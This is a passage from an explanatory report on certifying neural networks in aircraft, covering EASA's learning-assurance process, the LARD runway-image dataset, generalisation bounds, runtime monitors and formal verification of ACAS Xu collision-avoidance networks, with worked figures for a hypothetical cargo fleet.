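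### Controllers that learn to land in wind

There is little direct evidence about learned controllers in microbursts. *Robust Auto-landing Control of an agile Regional Jet Using Fuzzy Q-learning* (2023) comes close, with a controller that learns to land a simulated regional jet with poor natural stability. The controller combines Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation, with fuzzy rules that blend the actions for similar situations. The paper compares it with ordinary Q-learning and a conventional method in simulations that include severe gusts, sensor noise, faults in the control mechanisms and errors in the aircraft model.

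An autonomous controller that handles gusts well may still be unable to escape a microburst. A gust that takes energy from the aircraft usually gives it back soon afterwards, so a controller can do well by holding its course and waiting. If it waited in a microburst, it would lose time in which full thrust could have helped.

A neural network trained on the ten downbursts whose measurements EASA publishes could also learn manoeuvres that work in those ten and fail in an eleventh. Conventional guidance carries less of this risk because engineers can read its rules and see whether they rely on details of a particular storm. The regulator would need to test a learned controller in storms kept out of training, including some with different shapes, and compare its results with those of the simple 15-degree rule.

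## Judging a neural network by its data and development

Regulators approve ordinary flight software mainly by reviewing records of how it was developed. EASA wants to extend this method to neural networks by examining the data and the training as well as the code.

### How DO-178C works

Under DO-178C, engineers first write high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. They then derive low-level requirements from these, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without asking further questions. At each step they record links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to the requirement it implements.

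In the earlier landing example, the high-level requirement is that the flare begins at a height of 12 metres. A low-level requirement might be that the program reads the height 20 times a second and begins the flare after two consecutive readings of 12 metres or less. Testers work from these requirements, not from the code. They feed in a normal descent, a single false reading of 10 metres, a reading of exactly 12 metres, and a loss of the altimeter signal.

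A tool then records which parts of the code the tests have run, a measure called structural coverage. This can reveal behaviour that nobody asked for, even when every requirement has passed its tests. Suppose the tests never ran a few lines that discard any height differing from the previous one by more than 5 metres. The engineers have to find out whether a test or requirement is missing, or the lines don't belong there. If they left the lines in, the software would reject a correct reading when the aircraft crossed a 6-metre sea wall and keep using the old height.

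The standard also requires someone other than the author to verify the work for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, compared with 5 of 62 at Level C. The regulator, or an engineer acting for it, usually reviews the project four times: after planning, during development, during testing and at the end.

### Why full coverage means little for a neural network

The program that runs a neural network is short and repeats the same few lines for every layer. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which the program reads as data. Processing one picture of a dry runway at noon can run all of those lines and use every weight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent code coverage.

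The hypothetical cargo fleet's network misplaces the runway when low sun shines on its wet surface. Full code coverage in testing wouldn't reveal this error, because the network has no separate lines of code for wet runways that the tests could have missed.

Engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements. They also struggle to list the ways it could fail because, as the FAA notes, they may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

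The FAA's strategy separates the trained network, which is a mathematical function, from the conventional hardware and software that calculate it. DO-178C still works for the conventional part because engineers can trace the code to the list of weights and show that the flight computer does the arithmetic correctly. But a computer can correctly calculate a bad function, so the developer needs other evidence that the function itself is good.

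### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA calls that other evidence "learning assurance". It should show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as required on new inputs.

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The developer works down from requirements to data and training, up through tests of the trained network, down again to install it on the flight computer, and up to verify it in the aircraft.

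*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a public set of about 110,000 artificial images for training and testing networks that find runways. Three of its sources are virtual globes, such as Google Earth, and two are flight simulators. A team from Airbus, Thales and French research bodies built the set for research, so its gaps would be faults only if a developer relied on it to certify a product.

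The developer has to define the operating conditions as ranges precise enough to decide whether any given image falls inside them. LARD 2.0 covers aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres before the start of the runway, within 3 degrees of the centreline and on a descent angle between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The aircraft may bank by up to 30 degrees at the far end of that range and up to 10 degrees over the last 2,500 metres. The runway must have painted threshold stripes, and the weather is ideal.

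Datasets often leave out conditions that matter in service. The first version of LARD included only airports with one runway, although airports with two or more handle about 80 per cent of commercial traffic. A network trained on that version would never have had to tell parallel runways apart. The new version fixes this, but it still wouldn't be enough for the cargo fleet, because the network has to keep guiding the aircraft after it comes within 280 metres of the runway. On a normal 3-degree descent, the aircraft is still about 30 metres up at that point.

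The data requirements specify which images the developer needs, where they may come from and how accurate their labels must be. LARD's images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a 60-degree field of view, so a runway 45 metres wide takes up about 7 pixels at 6,000 metres and 140 at 280 metres. A 3-metre labelling error is about half a pixel at 6,000 metres and nearly 10 pixels at 280 metres.

Errors of that size do occur, because the same coordinates can fall in slightly different places in different image sources. Bougacha and colleagues therefore made a separate list of runway corners for each source. They photographed every runway end from directly above in the simulated world, marked the corners by hand in 500 of the pictures, and trained another neural network to find them in the rest.

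Consistent label errors are the most dangerous. If the labelling network put every corner 3 metres too far left, the landing network would learn to do the same. The test labels would contain the same error, so the landing network would get a perfect score.

The developer has to show that the data are both complete and representative. Data are complete if they include every relevant combination of conditions, and representative if each combination appears about as often as it does in service. The two requirements can conflict.

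Each added condition multiplies the number of images needed to cover every combination. Ten conditions with four possible values each have about a million combinations, while LARD has 110,000 images. A developer could cover every *pair* of values with far fewer images, but might miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together.

Even perfectly representative data can fail to reveal a weakness in rare conditions. Low sun on a wet runway occurs on 1 approach in 1,000, so it would appear in about 55 of 55,000 representative images. The cargo fleet's network gets 1 in 100 such approaches wrong, so it has a 58 per cent chance of making no mistakes on those 55. With 5,000 such images, the developer could expect to find about 50 errors, but would then have to give those images less weight when estimating the overall failure rate, as in importance sampling.

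The aircraft positions in LARD need the same correction. Bougacha and colleagues spread them evenly across the permitted ranges, so aircraft near the edge are as common as aircraft near the centreline. This covers the edges well, but real approaches cluster around the centre, so an error rate measured on these images is not a failure rate per landing.

Cleaning the data can create new gaps. The team began with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because their satellite images were poor. They then generated about 150,000 images and kept 110,000. The rejected images included views from positions inside a hillside, which are presumably most common at airports surrounded by mountains. Each rejection may be reasonable by itself, but the developer must check whether the remaining images still represent the difficult airports.

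During training, the developer records the data, settings and software so that engineers can trace how each version was produced. EASA prefers not to rely on the training software for safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer who claims that the training process reliably produces a safe network should also have that software qualified, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that purpose.

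A typical fault at this stage is that the network learns the peculiarities of its training images. Bougacha and colleagues trained a separate network on each of five image sources. The one trained only on the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on everything else, which they attribute to the simulator's runway models and textures. Training on all five sources gave the best average result.

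The developer **tests the final network on independent data**, meaning images that played no part in its development, including some with noise or other small disturbances. The LARD dataset has about half its airports in the training set and half in the test set. Splitting individual images instead could have put the same runway in both sets, and the network could then have recognized it from its surroundings.

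Some dependence remains even after a split by airport. The test images come from the same five sources as the training images, so a good score doesn't show that the network will work with a real camera. Each runway also appears many times, so the images don't amount to 55,000 separate trials. If the network's mistakes depend mainly on the airport, the test includes only about 130 trials. By the 3/*n* formula, a perfect result would show only that fewer than about 2.3 per cent of similar airports cause trouble.

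The choice of score also matters. Bougacha and colleagues trained one network only on runways within the operating conditions and another that also learned runways slightly outside them. The first scored 0.70 out of 1 on runways strictly within the conditions, and the second scored 0.63. But the score counted every runway detected outside the conditions as a false alarm. The second network correctly found 7,808 of the 8,178 runways just outside the conditions, while the first found 4,632. Neither score gives the probability of a dangerous position error, because these networks only draw a box around the runway. Later stages would have to find its corners and calculate the aircraft's position.

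After testing, the developer fixes the weights and puts them under configuration control, so that nobody can change them without a record. The flight computer usually has less memory and processing power than the training computer, so engineers may have to store the weights less precisely. If they round weights between −1 and 1 to 256 possible values, each weight can change by up to 0.004. One such change is harmless, but millions can shift the estimated runway position. EASA asks the developer to document every conversion and show that it hasn't degraded the network's behaviour. The obvious check is to run the same test images through the original and converted networks and compare the outputs, including for the rare conditions where the network has the least margin for error.

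Engineers then verify the network again in the aircraft, with the real camera, computer and landing software. They may find that the windscreen adds a reflection that no training image contained, or that images reach the software a fraction of a second late. At 70 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts the calculated position 14 metres behind the aircraft. If the developer later changes the computer, the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically, and engineers must work out which checks to repeat.

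EASA has further requirements for explainability, and it is considering formal proof and runtime monitors as additional evidence.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

Among EASA's objectives is a quantified generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data already used. In one of the simplest versions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

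true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

Here *n* is the number of independent training images and *M* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The bound gets worse as *M* grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that fits the training images by luck.

Suppose the cargo fleet's network has one million weights, each stored as one of 256 values. Then *M* is 256 to the power of one million, and ln *M* is about 5.5 million. With 55,000 training images and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is about 7.1. The formula therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is no more than 710 percentage points above the training error rate, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. To bring the difference down to 1 percentage point, the developer would need 28 billion independent images.

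A separate test set gives a much better result. The developer chooses one network before the test, so *M* is 1. With 55,000 independent test images, the true error rate is then no more than about 0.5 percentage points above the measured one. That could be useful for an advisory system, but in a landing system an error rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 500 errors a year in the cargo fleet.

For very low error rates, this formula also gives a looser limit than the 3/*n* formula does when the network makes no errors in the test. Mathematicians have derived better bounds that use other measures of a network's complexity. But proving an error rate of at most one in a billion from examples alone still takes billions of them.

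A bound calculated from LARD would also apply only to artificial images in ideal weather. EASA expects developers to combine bounds with extensive testing on varied and difficult data. It has funded a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods.

### The rules in autumn 2026

Neither EASA nor the FAA has a complete set of rules for certifying learned components. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet replied to comments on the proposal. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, is writing a joint industry standard with SAE International, the American engineering body behind ARP4754B. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is listed as an unpublished draft on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

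| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025, comments closed March 2026 | General requirements for Level 1 and 2 systems: assurance, human factors and ethics |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned | Applies those requirements to separate areas of aviation |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed third issue | Released 3 June 2026, comments closed 12 August | Guidance that adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 and symbolic AI (systems that reason with written rules) |
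| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 | Principles and a work plan |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning up to Level C |

The second proposal matters most to manufacturers, because it will connect the general requirements to the rules for particular products and operations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it would follow in 2026. In the meantime, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects, based on its concept papers.

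The FAA has chosen to learn from projects before writing general rules. It agrees with each applicant on the required evidence in a document called an issue paper. In its roadmap, the FAA scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a memo on machine learning for late 2024, and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but set no date for an advisory circular, the usual form for general guidance. In 2024, the FAA thought harmonized methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI.

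The industry standard has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE once gave a target date of 31 December 2025, but by August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

Even when it appears, the first edition will leave out a great deal:

- It covers only supervised learning, so it won't apply to landing controllers trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard would need for those in June 2027.
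- It excludes networks that go on learning in service.
- It excludes Levels A and B, the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.
- It leaves information security and human factors to separate work.

EASA has also said that it will at first accept only learned components below Level B. Under either policy, the cargo fleet's network could not be solely responsible for preventing a catastrophic landing error. ARP4754B can allow a lower level for one part of a system if an independent part prevents the catastrophe, so the developer might pair a Level C network with a conventional Level A safeguard. Most of the confidence in the landing would then have to come from the safeguard.

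### Starting with a minor function

The runway-sign system from Pai's paper is a more realistic first application. Losing its warning is a minor failure, which corresponds to Level D, a level the draft standard covers.

By the 3/*n* formula, a developer could demonstrate Pai's limit of 2 failures in 10,000 flights by completing 15,000 flights without a failure. The cargo fleet flies that many in under two months, with pilots watching for signs as usual. The developer would still have to define a failure carefully. A sign stays in view for many camera frames, so missing it in one frame may not matter as long as the network detects it before the aircraft has passed. The flights would also have to include enough airports, seasons and lighting conditions to represent later service.

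Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, has already followed a similar route with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a Level D function. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an issue paper.

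The altitude network is easier to check than the sign system because it replaces a conventional algorithm that takes too much computing. Engineers can still run that algorithm on the ground to get a reference answer for as many inputs as they like. No formula gives the right answer for a photograph of a sign, so people have to label real images or generate artificial ones.

### Does a good process mean a low failure rate?

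According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The agency wants requirements for the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. It also wants to know what the network does outside its operating conditions.

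A developer could follow every step of the development process and still produce a network with a dangerous weakness. Even when engineers find a mistake, they have to add data and retrain the network, which may remove the mistake, reduce it or create another.

Defenders of the process approach can cite the safety record of conventional aircraft systems. SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their standard as performance-based, with development objectives that depend on the effect of a failure. A developer who follows it must therefore meet performance requirements as well as keep good records.

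The best argument for judging a network by its data and development is that test results can't be trusted without evidence of how it was developed and tested. The 3/*n* formula is valid only if the test images are correctly labelled, independent of each other, representative of service and absent from the training data. A regulator can't confirm any of this by examining the finished network. If the developer tried 50 versions on the same test set and kept the one with the fewest errors, only the development record would show that the score overstated the network's performance.

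This argument justifies demanding a good process, but it doesn't show how low a failure rate the process achieves. For that, regulators would need service records from earlier networks developed in the same way. If 60 comparable systems all met their failure-rate limits, the 3/*n* formula would support the claim that at least 95 per cent of such systems do. Testing 60 functions like the runway-sign system, each needing 15,000 flights without a failure, would take 900,000 flights, or about a week of the world's airline traffic. Testing 60 landing networks with a limit of one error in a billion would take 180 billion landings, or more than 4,000 years of the same traffic.

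## Limiting the harm from a neural network's errors

If developers can't prove that a neural network is reliable enough, they can assume that it will sometimes be wrong and stop its errors from reaching the controls. A runtime monitor checks the network in flight and rejects a bad output or hands control to a backup. Engineers keep the monitor and the backup simple enough to verify by conventional methods, so most of the safety case depends on them.

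Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" that control engineers proposed in 1998. In this design, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, proven one takes over if the first misbehaves. The main aviation standard for this approach is ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an American standards organization, wrote it for drones but expects that parts of it may suit aircraft with pilots on board.

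### One control cycle

Suppose one of the invented cargo fleet's aircraft is 100 metres above the ground on its approach. Under F3269, a control cycle could run like this:

1. The network reads a camera image and places the aircraft 2 metres left of the centreline.
2. Conventional software checks that the data are recent and physically possible. It would discard a position that jumped 30 metres sideways in a tenth of a second.
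3. The monitor compares the network's position with one from satellite navigation. It also checks how far the aircraft has strayed from the centreline.
4. If both checks pass, a switch sends the network's position to the landing software. If either fails, the switch selects the backup.
5. The backup, also conventional software, flies a go-around.

The satellite position only has to be accurate enough to reveal an error that would put the aircraft off the runway, so it can be less accurate than a landing requires.

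The monitor has to react before the aircraft reaches the safety limit, because the backup needs time to work. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the centreline, the monitor is set to react at 8 metres, and a bad position estimate makes the aircraft drift sideways at 2 metres per second. If the monitor and switch take one second and the backup then slows the drift steadily to zero over two more, the aircraft ends up 12 metres from the centreline. If the monitor and switch took three seconds, it would end up 16 metres away, which is outside the limit.

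ASTM requires the designer to work out where the monitor can detect errors and where the backup can keep the aircraft safe, and to use the system only where both are possible. If the monitor needs satellite signals and the backup is a go-around that needs 15 metres of height, nothing protects the aircraft from the network's errors when someone jams the signals or during the last 15 metres of descent. The designer must add another monitor or backup for those cases, or not use the network in them.

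According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the function they protect, which would be Level A for this landing. The network does not need to meet that level. ASTM presents this arrangement as a way to update a network after certification with less new approval work. But a retrained network may make new kinds of errors, so the developer would still have to check that the monitor catches them.

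### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used this design since 2014 in the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the pilot as the fallible component. ASTM uses Auto GCAS as an example and classes the pilot as the "unassured function", because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

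The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. It waits until the last moment, then takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for public servants, describes an F-16 that went into a 55-degree dive with its pilot unconscious. The system rolled the aircraft and raised its nose as the pilot was coming round.

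Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These saves show that the design can work in service, but not how often it fails, because the count leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and any crashes the system should have prevented.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a landing monitor because the terrain is already mapped and the safe response is always to move away from it. A landing aircraft has to approach the ground, so its monitor must distinguish a correct approach from one that is 40 metres to the side.

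### Multiplying the errors

Suppose the cargo fleet uses a cruder network than in earlier examples, one that makes a dangerous error on 1 landing in 1,000. The monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, a dangerous error gets through on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 landing in a million

That is 500 times the two per billion landings allowed for the fleet's two-hour flights and 1,000 times the FAA's stricter limit of one in a billion.

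The result is much worse if some causes defeat the network and the monitor together. If *p* is the network's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that also disable the monitor, and *m* is the monitor's miss rate for the rest, the combined rate is

*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

| Share of errors that also disable the monitor | Monitor's miss rate for other errors | Dangerous errors that get through |
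|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million landings |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in a million |

With a 1 per cent overlap, the fleet would have about one undetected error a year instead of one every ten years. Making the monitor perfect in all other cases would hardly help. The developer would do better to look for shared causes, such as a camera that supplies both components or an error in a runway database that both use. Using different programming teams isn't enough, since Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs.

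The backup also has to be very reliable. This network would trigger it on about 1 landing in 1,000, or 100 times a year. If the backup failed once in 10,000 uses, it would cause a failure on 1 landing in 10 million, which is 100 times the stricter limit.

### Why extra camera frames add little

A camera takes many images during an approach, so the developer might design the software to ignore an error that appears in only a few of them. This works for errors that come and go at random, but not for errors with a lasting cause, such as glare.

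Pai works out the figures for the system that warns taxiing crews about no-entry signs. It takes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of 7 or more is

Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12 − *i*), for *i* = 7 to 12, or about 0.00005

The system would then miss 1 sign in 20,000, which is well within Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000.

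The misses are not independent, because all 12 images show the same sign in nearly the same light. In Pai's example, the system has to detect a sign within 85 metres while the aircraft taxis at up to 15 metres per second. Allowing three seconds for the pilot to react and enough distance to brake leaves little more than a second for the images. A network with fixed weights that gets one image wrong will probably get the next one wrong too.

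Suppose 1 sign in 100 stands in glare that makes the network miss it in nearly every image. The network could still miss the sign in only 10 per cent of images overall, but the system would miss at least 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

Pai accepts the assumption of independence for setting requirements, but not for showing that the finished system meets them. For that, the developer has to test real sequences of images and count the missed signs, because a good score on single images could hide the effect of glare.

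### Checking the answer against the runway's shape

A monitor can also check whether the network's answer is geometrically possible. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only the network's outputs, unlike monitors that read its internal features.

Their network estimates where the runway's four corners are in the image. It also gives a standard deviation for each coordinate, called its predictive uncertainty, which should be larger when the image is harder. The monitor then works roughly as follows:

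1. It finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. It calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from that position.
3. It divides each remaining difference by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
4. It rejects the network's answer if the total is too large.

Satellite navigation receivers use a similar check to find a faulty satellite signal.

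The runway's four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements that can reveal an error. If the predicted uncertainties are correct, the sum of squared mismatches, scaled by those uncertainties, exceeds a threshold *T* for a sound answer with probability e^(−*T*/2). A threshold of 13.8 gives about one false alarm in 1,000 images.

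The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues found that the predicted standard deviations should be about 20 per cent larger. Without that correction, the same threshold would give about one false alarm per 120 images.

The test of the system used 1,261 images from the first version of LARD, the runway dataset. The average error in a corner's position was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When this error was recreated in all the images, the monitor's totals were clearly higher than for normal outputs.

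The test covers only one kind of error, which the researchers introduced artificially. Even if the monitor had caught all 1,261 cases, the 3/*n* formula would show only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 400 errors of this kind. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs validation on real-world images.

The monitor can't detect an error that moves all four corners consistently. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, the corners will fit an aircraft position perfectly, but that position will be wrong by the distance between the runways. A comparison with satellite navigation could catch this error, so the developer might use both checks. The network's own uncertainty estimate would not be a reliable warning, because a network can assign high confidence to a badly wrong output in conditions its training didn't cover.

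### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Engineers can sometimes prove before flight that a network will never make a particular mistake. Much of this work concerns ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. ACAS Xa tells airline pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for drones, can also command turns. The designers calculate a score for each possible instruction in each situation and store the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and chooses the instruction with the highest score.

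These tables are too big for current aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the raw version as hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu's turns takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the scores. If a network reproduces them badly, it could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

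In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can search for such mistakes or prove that there are none. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check.

Take a network with two units and the output

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, 1 − *x*)

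Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. A quick estimate treats the two terms of *y* separately. Each can reach 1, so *y* might reach 2, and the proof fails. A case-by-case check shows that neither term is negative in this range, so *y* = *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1, and the property holds.

Every extra unit can double the number of cases a verifier must check. The early ACAS Xu networks had 300 units each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex made the problem manageable by splitting it into cases only where necessary, but its computing time still grows very quickly with network size.

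Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. One was that the network would command a strong right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved most of the properties for the networks they tested, found violations of two and timed out on another. In one of the violated properties, the aircraft were far apart in altitude and the previous instruction was a gentle left turn. The network should have continued the turn or indicated that the conflict was over, but for some inputs it did neither.

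Each of these properties concerns a single instruction, but a series of reasonable instructions can still end in a collision. Christensen and colleagues report that later researchers proved collision-avoidance properties over whole encounters for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified systems based on ACAS X. However, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found that an aircraft following the early ACAS Xu networks could collide with another in simulation, even when sensors were perfect and the other aircraft flew in a straight line.

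### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues avoid a difficult proof by checking the network at every point in the table. Wherever it gives the wrong instruction, they store the right one in a second, smaller table, called the safety net. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger safety net.

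They tested this on HCAS, which commands turns, and VCAS, which commands climbs and descents:

| System | Points in the table | Average share the networks got right | Size of networks | Size of safety net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems respond in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer. Christensen and colleagues argue that the complete check also satisfies EASA's demand for a generalisation bound, because they test every point, leaving none unseen.

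The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes or more that the full ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS have far fewer points. A plain table storing the best instruction for each point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, and each safety-net system is larger than the corresponding table. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, but they haven't tried the method on the full ACAS X.

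The guarantee also applies only at the points. Between them, the software rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original system blends the scores of several neighbouring points. An earlier safety net, from 2021, had proofs for whole regions between points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Neither system is safer than the table it reproduces.

### Why runway images are harder

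A safety net needs a complete list of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images. Formal proof needs a rule stated in terms of the network's inputs. A rule for ACAS Xu can begin "if the other aircraft is less than 500 metres away", because distance is an input. A camera network's inputs are pixel brightness values. Nobody has a formula for which combinations of these show a runway, and an engineer who had one could use it instead of the network.

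Engineers can prove narrower claims about images. For example, they might prove that changing every pixel of one photograph by up to 1 per cent never moves the network's estimate of the runway's position by more than a metre. That proof would cover slight camera noise in that photograph, but not low sun on a wet runway, which changes large parts of an image by much more than 1 per cent.

Researchers have also replaced the camera with a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, then proved properties of the two networks together. The developer would still have to show that the generated images include everything a real camera might record.

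### The pilot as backup

Designers often rely on the pilot when the automatic backup fails. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot backed up by a conventional recovery system and by a pilot who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls.

When the aircraft is close to the ground, the pilot may not have time to help. With the descent and flare used in the earlier automatic landing example, an aircraft at 30 metres is about 12 seconds from touchdown. If the network fails there and the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft will have descended to about 12 metres. A pilot who needed more than ten seconds, like the Boeing test pilot in the 737 MAX simulator, would have less than two seconds left. A pilot on the ground would also have to wait for the video and commands to travel over the radio link.

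The pilot and the camera can also fail for the same reason, since low sun on a wet runway may dazzle both. The developer can't include a reliable figure for this when multiplying the probabilities, because there is no accepted probability for pilot error.

A more reliable network also gives pilots less practice at taking over. With an error on 1 landing in 1,000, a pilot who makes 300 landings a year would face one about every three years. At 1 in 100,000, most pilots would never face one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. Airlines can make up for some of the lost practice with simulator training and regular manual landings.

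Having fewer pilots makes it harder to rely on them as a backup. In 2025, a study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone is as safe as normal two-pilot flying. The concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and the time a resting pilot needs to become fully alert.

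### False alarms and risky backups

A monitor that rejects too many good answers can make flying more dangerous. Suppose the cargo fleet's monitor gives a false alarm on 1 landing in 1,000, causing 100 unnecessary go-arounds a year. If one go-around in a million ended in a fatal accident, false alarms alone would cause one fatal accident per billion landings, which is the entire limit.

The false-alarm rate for each image has to be much lower than the rate for each landing. A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 600 checks during a one-minute approach. If each check independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 45 per cent of approaches would have at least one. The developer could have the monitor wait for five bad images in a row before raising an alarm, but this would delay its response to a real error by about half a second, during which the aircraft travels 35 metres.

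A go-around also becomes riskier as the aircraft gets lower. At a descent rate of 3.7 metres per second, an aircraft that needs one second to switch to the backup and four more to stop descending loses about 11 metres. If the monitor rejects the network's position estimate below that height, the aircraft will touch the ground before it climbs. This may do no harm on a runway, but without that estimate the system can't confirm that the aircraft is over one.

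The developer could therefore use a different backup for the last few seconds. High on the approach, the monitor could order a go-around as soon as it detected a problem. Near the ground, the aircraft could complete the landing from its last accepted position, using motion sensors to track its movement since then. If the sensors measured sideways speed wrongly by 0.2 metres per second, the position would drift by only 1.4 metres during a seven-second flare. But any error in the last accepted position would remain until touchdown, even if the motion sensors were accurate.

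## Checking explanations offered as safety evidence

A developer who can't prove a low failure rate by testing may offer the regulator an explanation of why the network produces its outputs. A correct explanation could reveal a fault that wouldn't show up in thousands of test landings. But the assessor has to test the explanation as well as the network, because a wrong explanation could make a dangerous network look sound.

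### Three kinds of explanation

A design rationale gives the designer's reason for a requirement. In the earlier example, the monitor reacts when the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline because the aircraft will drift another 4 metres before the backup stops it, and the limit is 15 metres. Anyone can check this reasoning by adding the two distances, which gives 12 metres, and comparing the total with the limit.

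An explanation of the network describes how its weights turn an image into a runway position. Nobody chose the weights, so researchers have to work this out by experiment. Developers want an explanation so they can find faults before approval, and investigators want one after an accident.

A pilot message, such as "Go-around: runway position unreliable", gives the crew the reason for an action in a few words.

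One kind of explanation can be right while another is wrong. For example, the designer may have good reasons for requiring the network to use the painted runway markings, but the trained network may rely on the grass beside them instead. A display reading "Position from runway markings" would then be false, even if it were clear and timely.

### What EASA and the FAA ask for

EASA's 2024 concept paper calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". It sets separate objectives for explaining how the network works and for messages to pilots.

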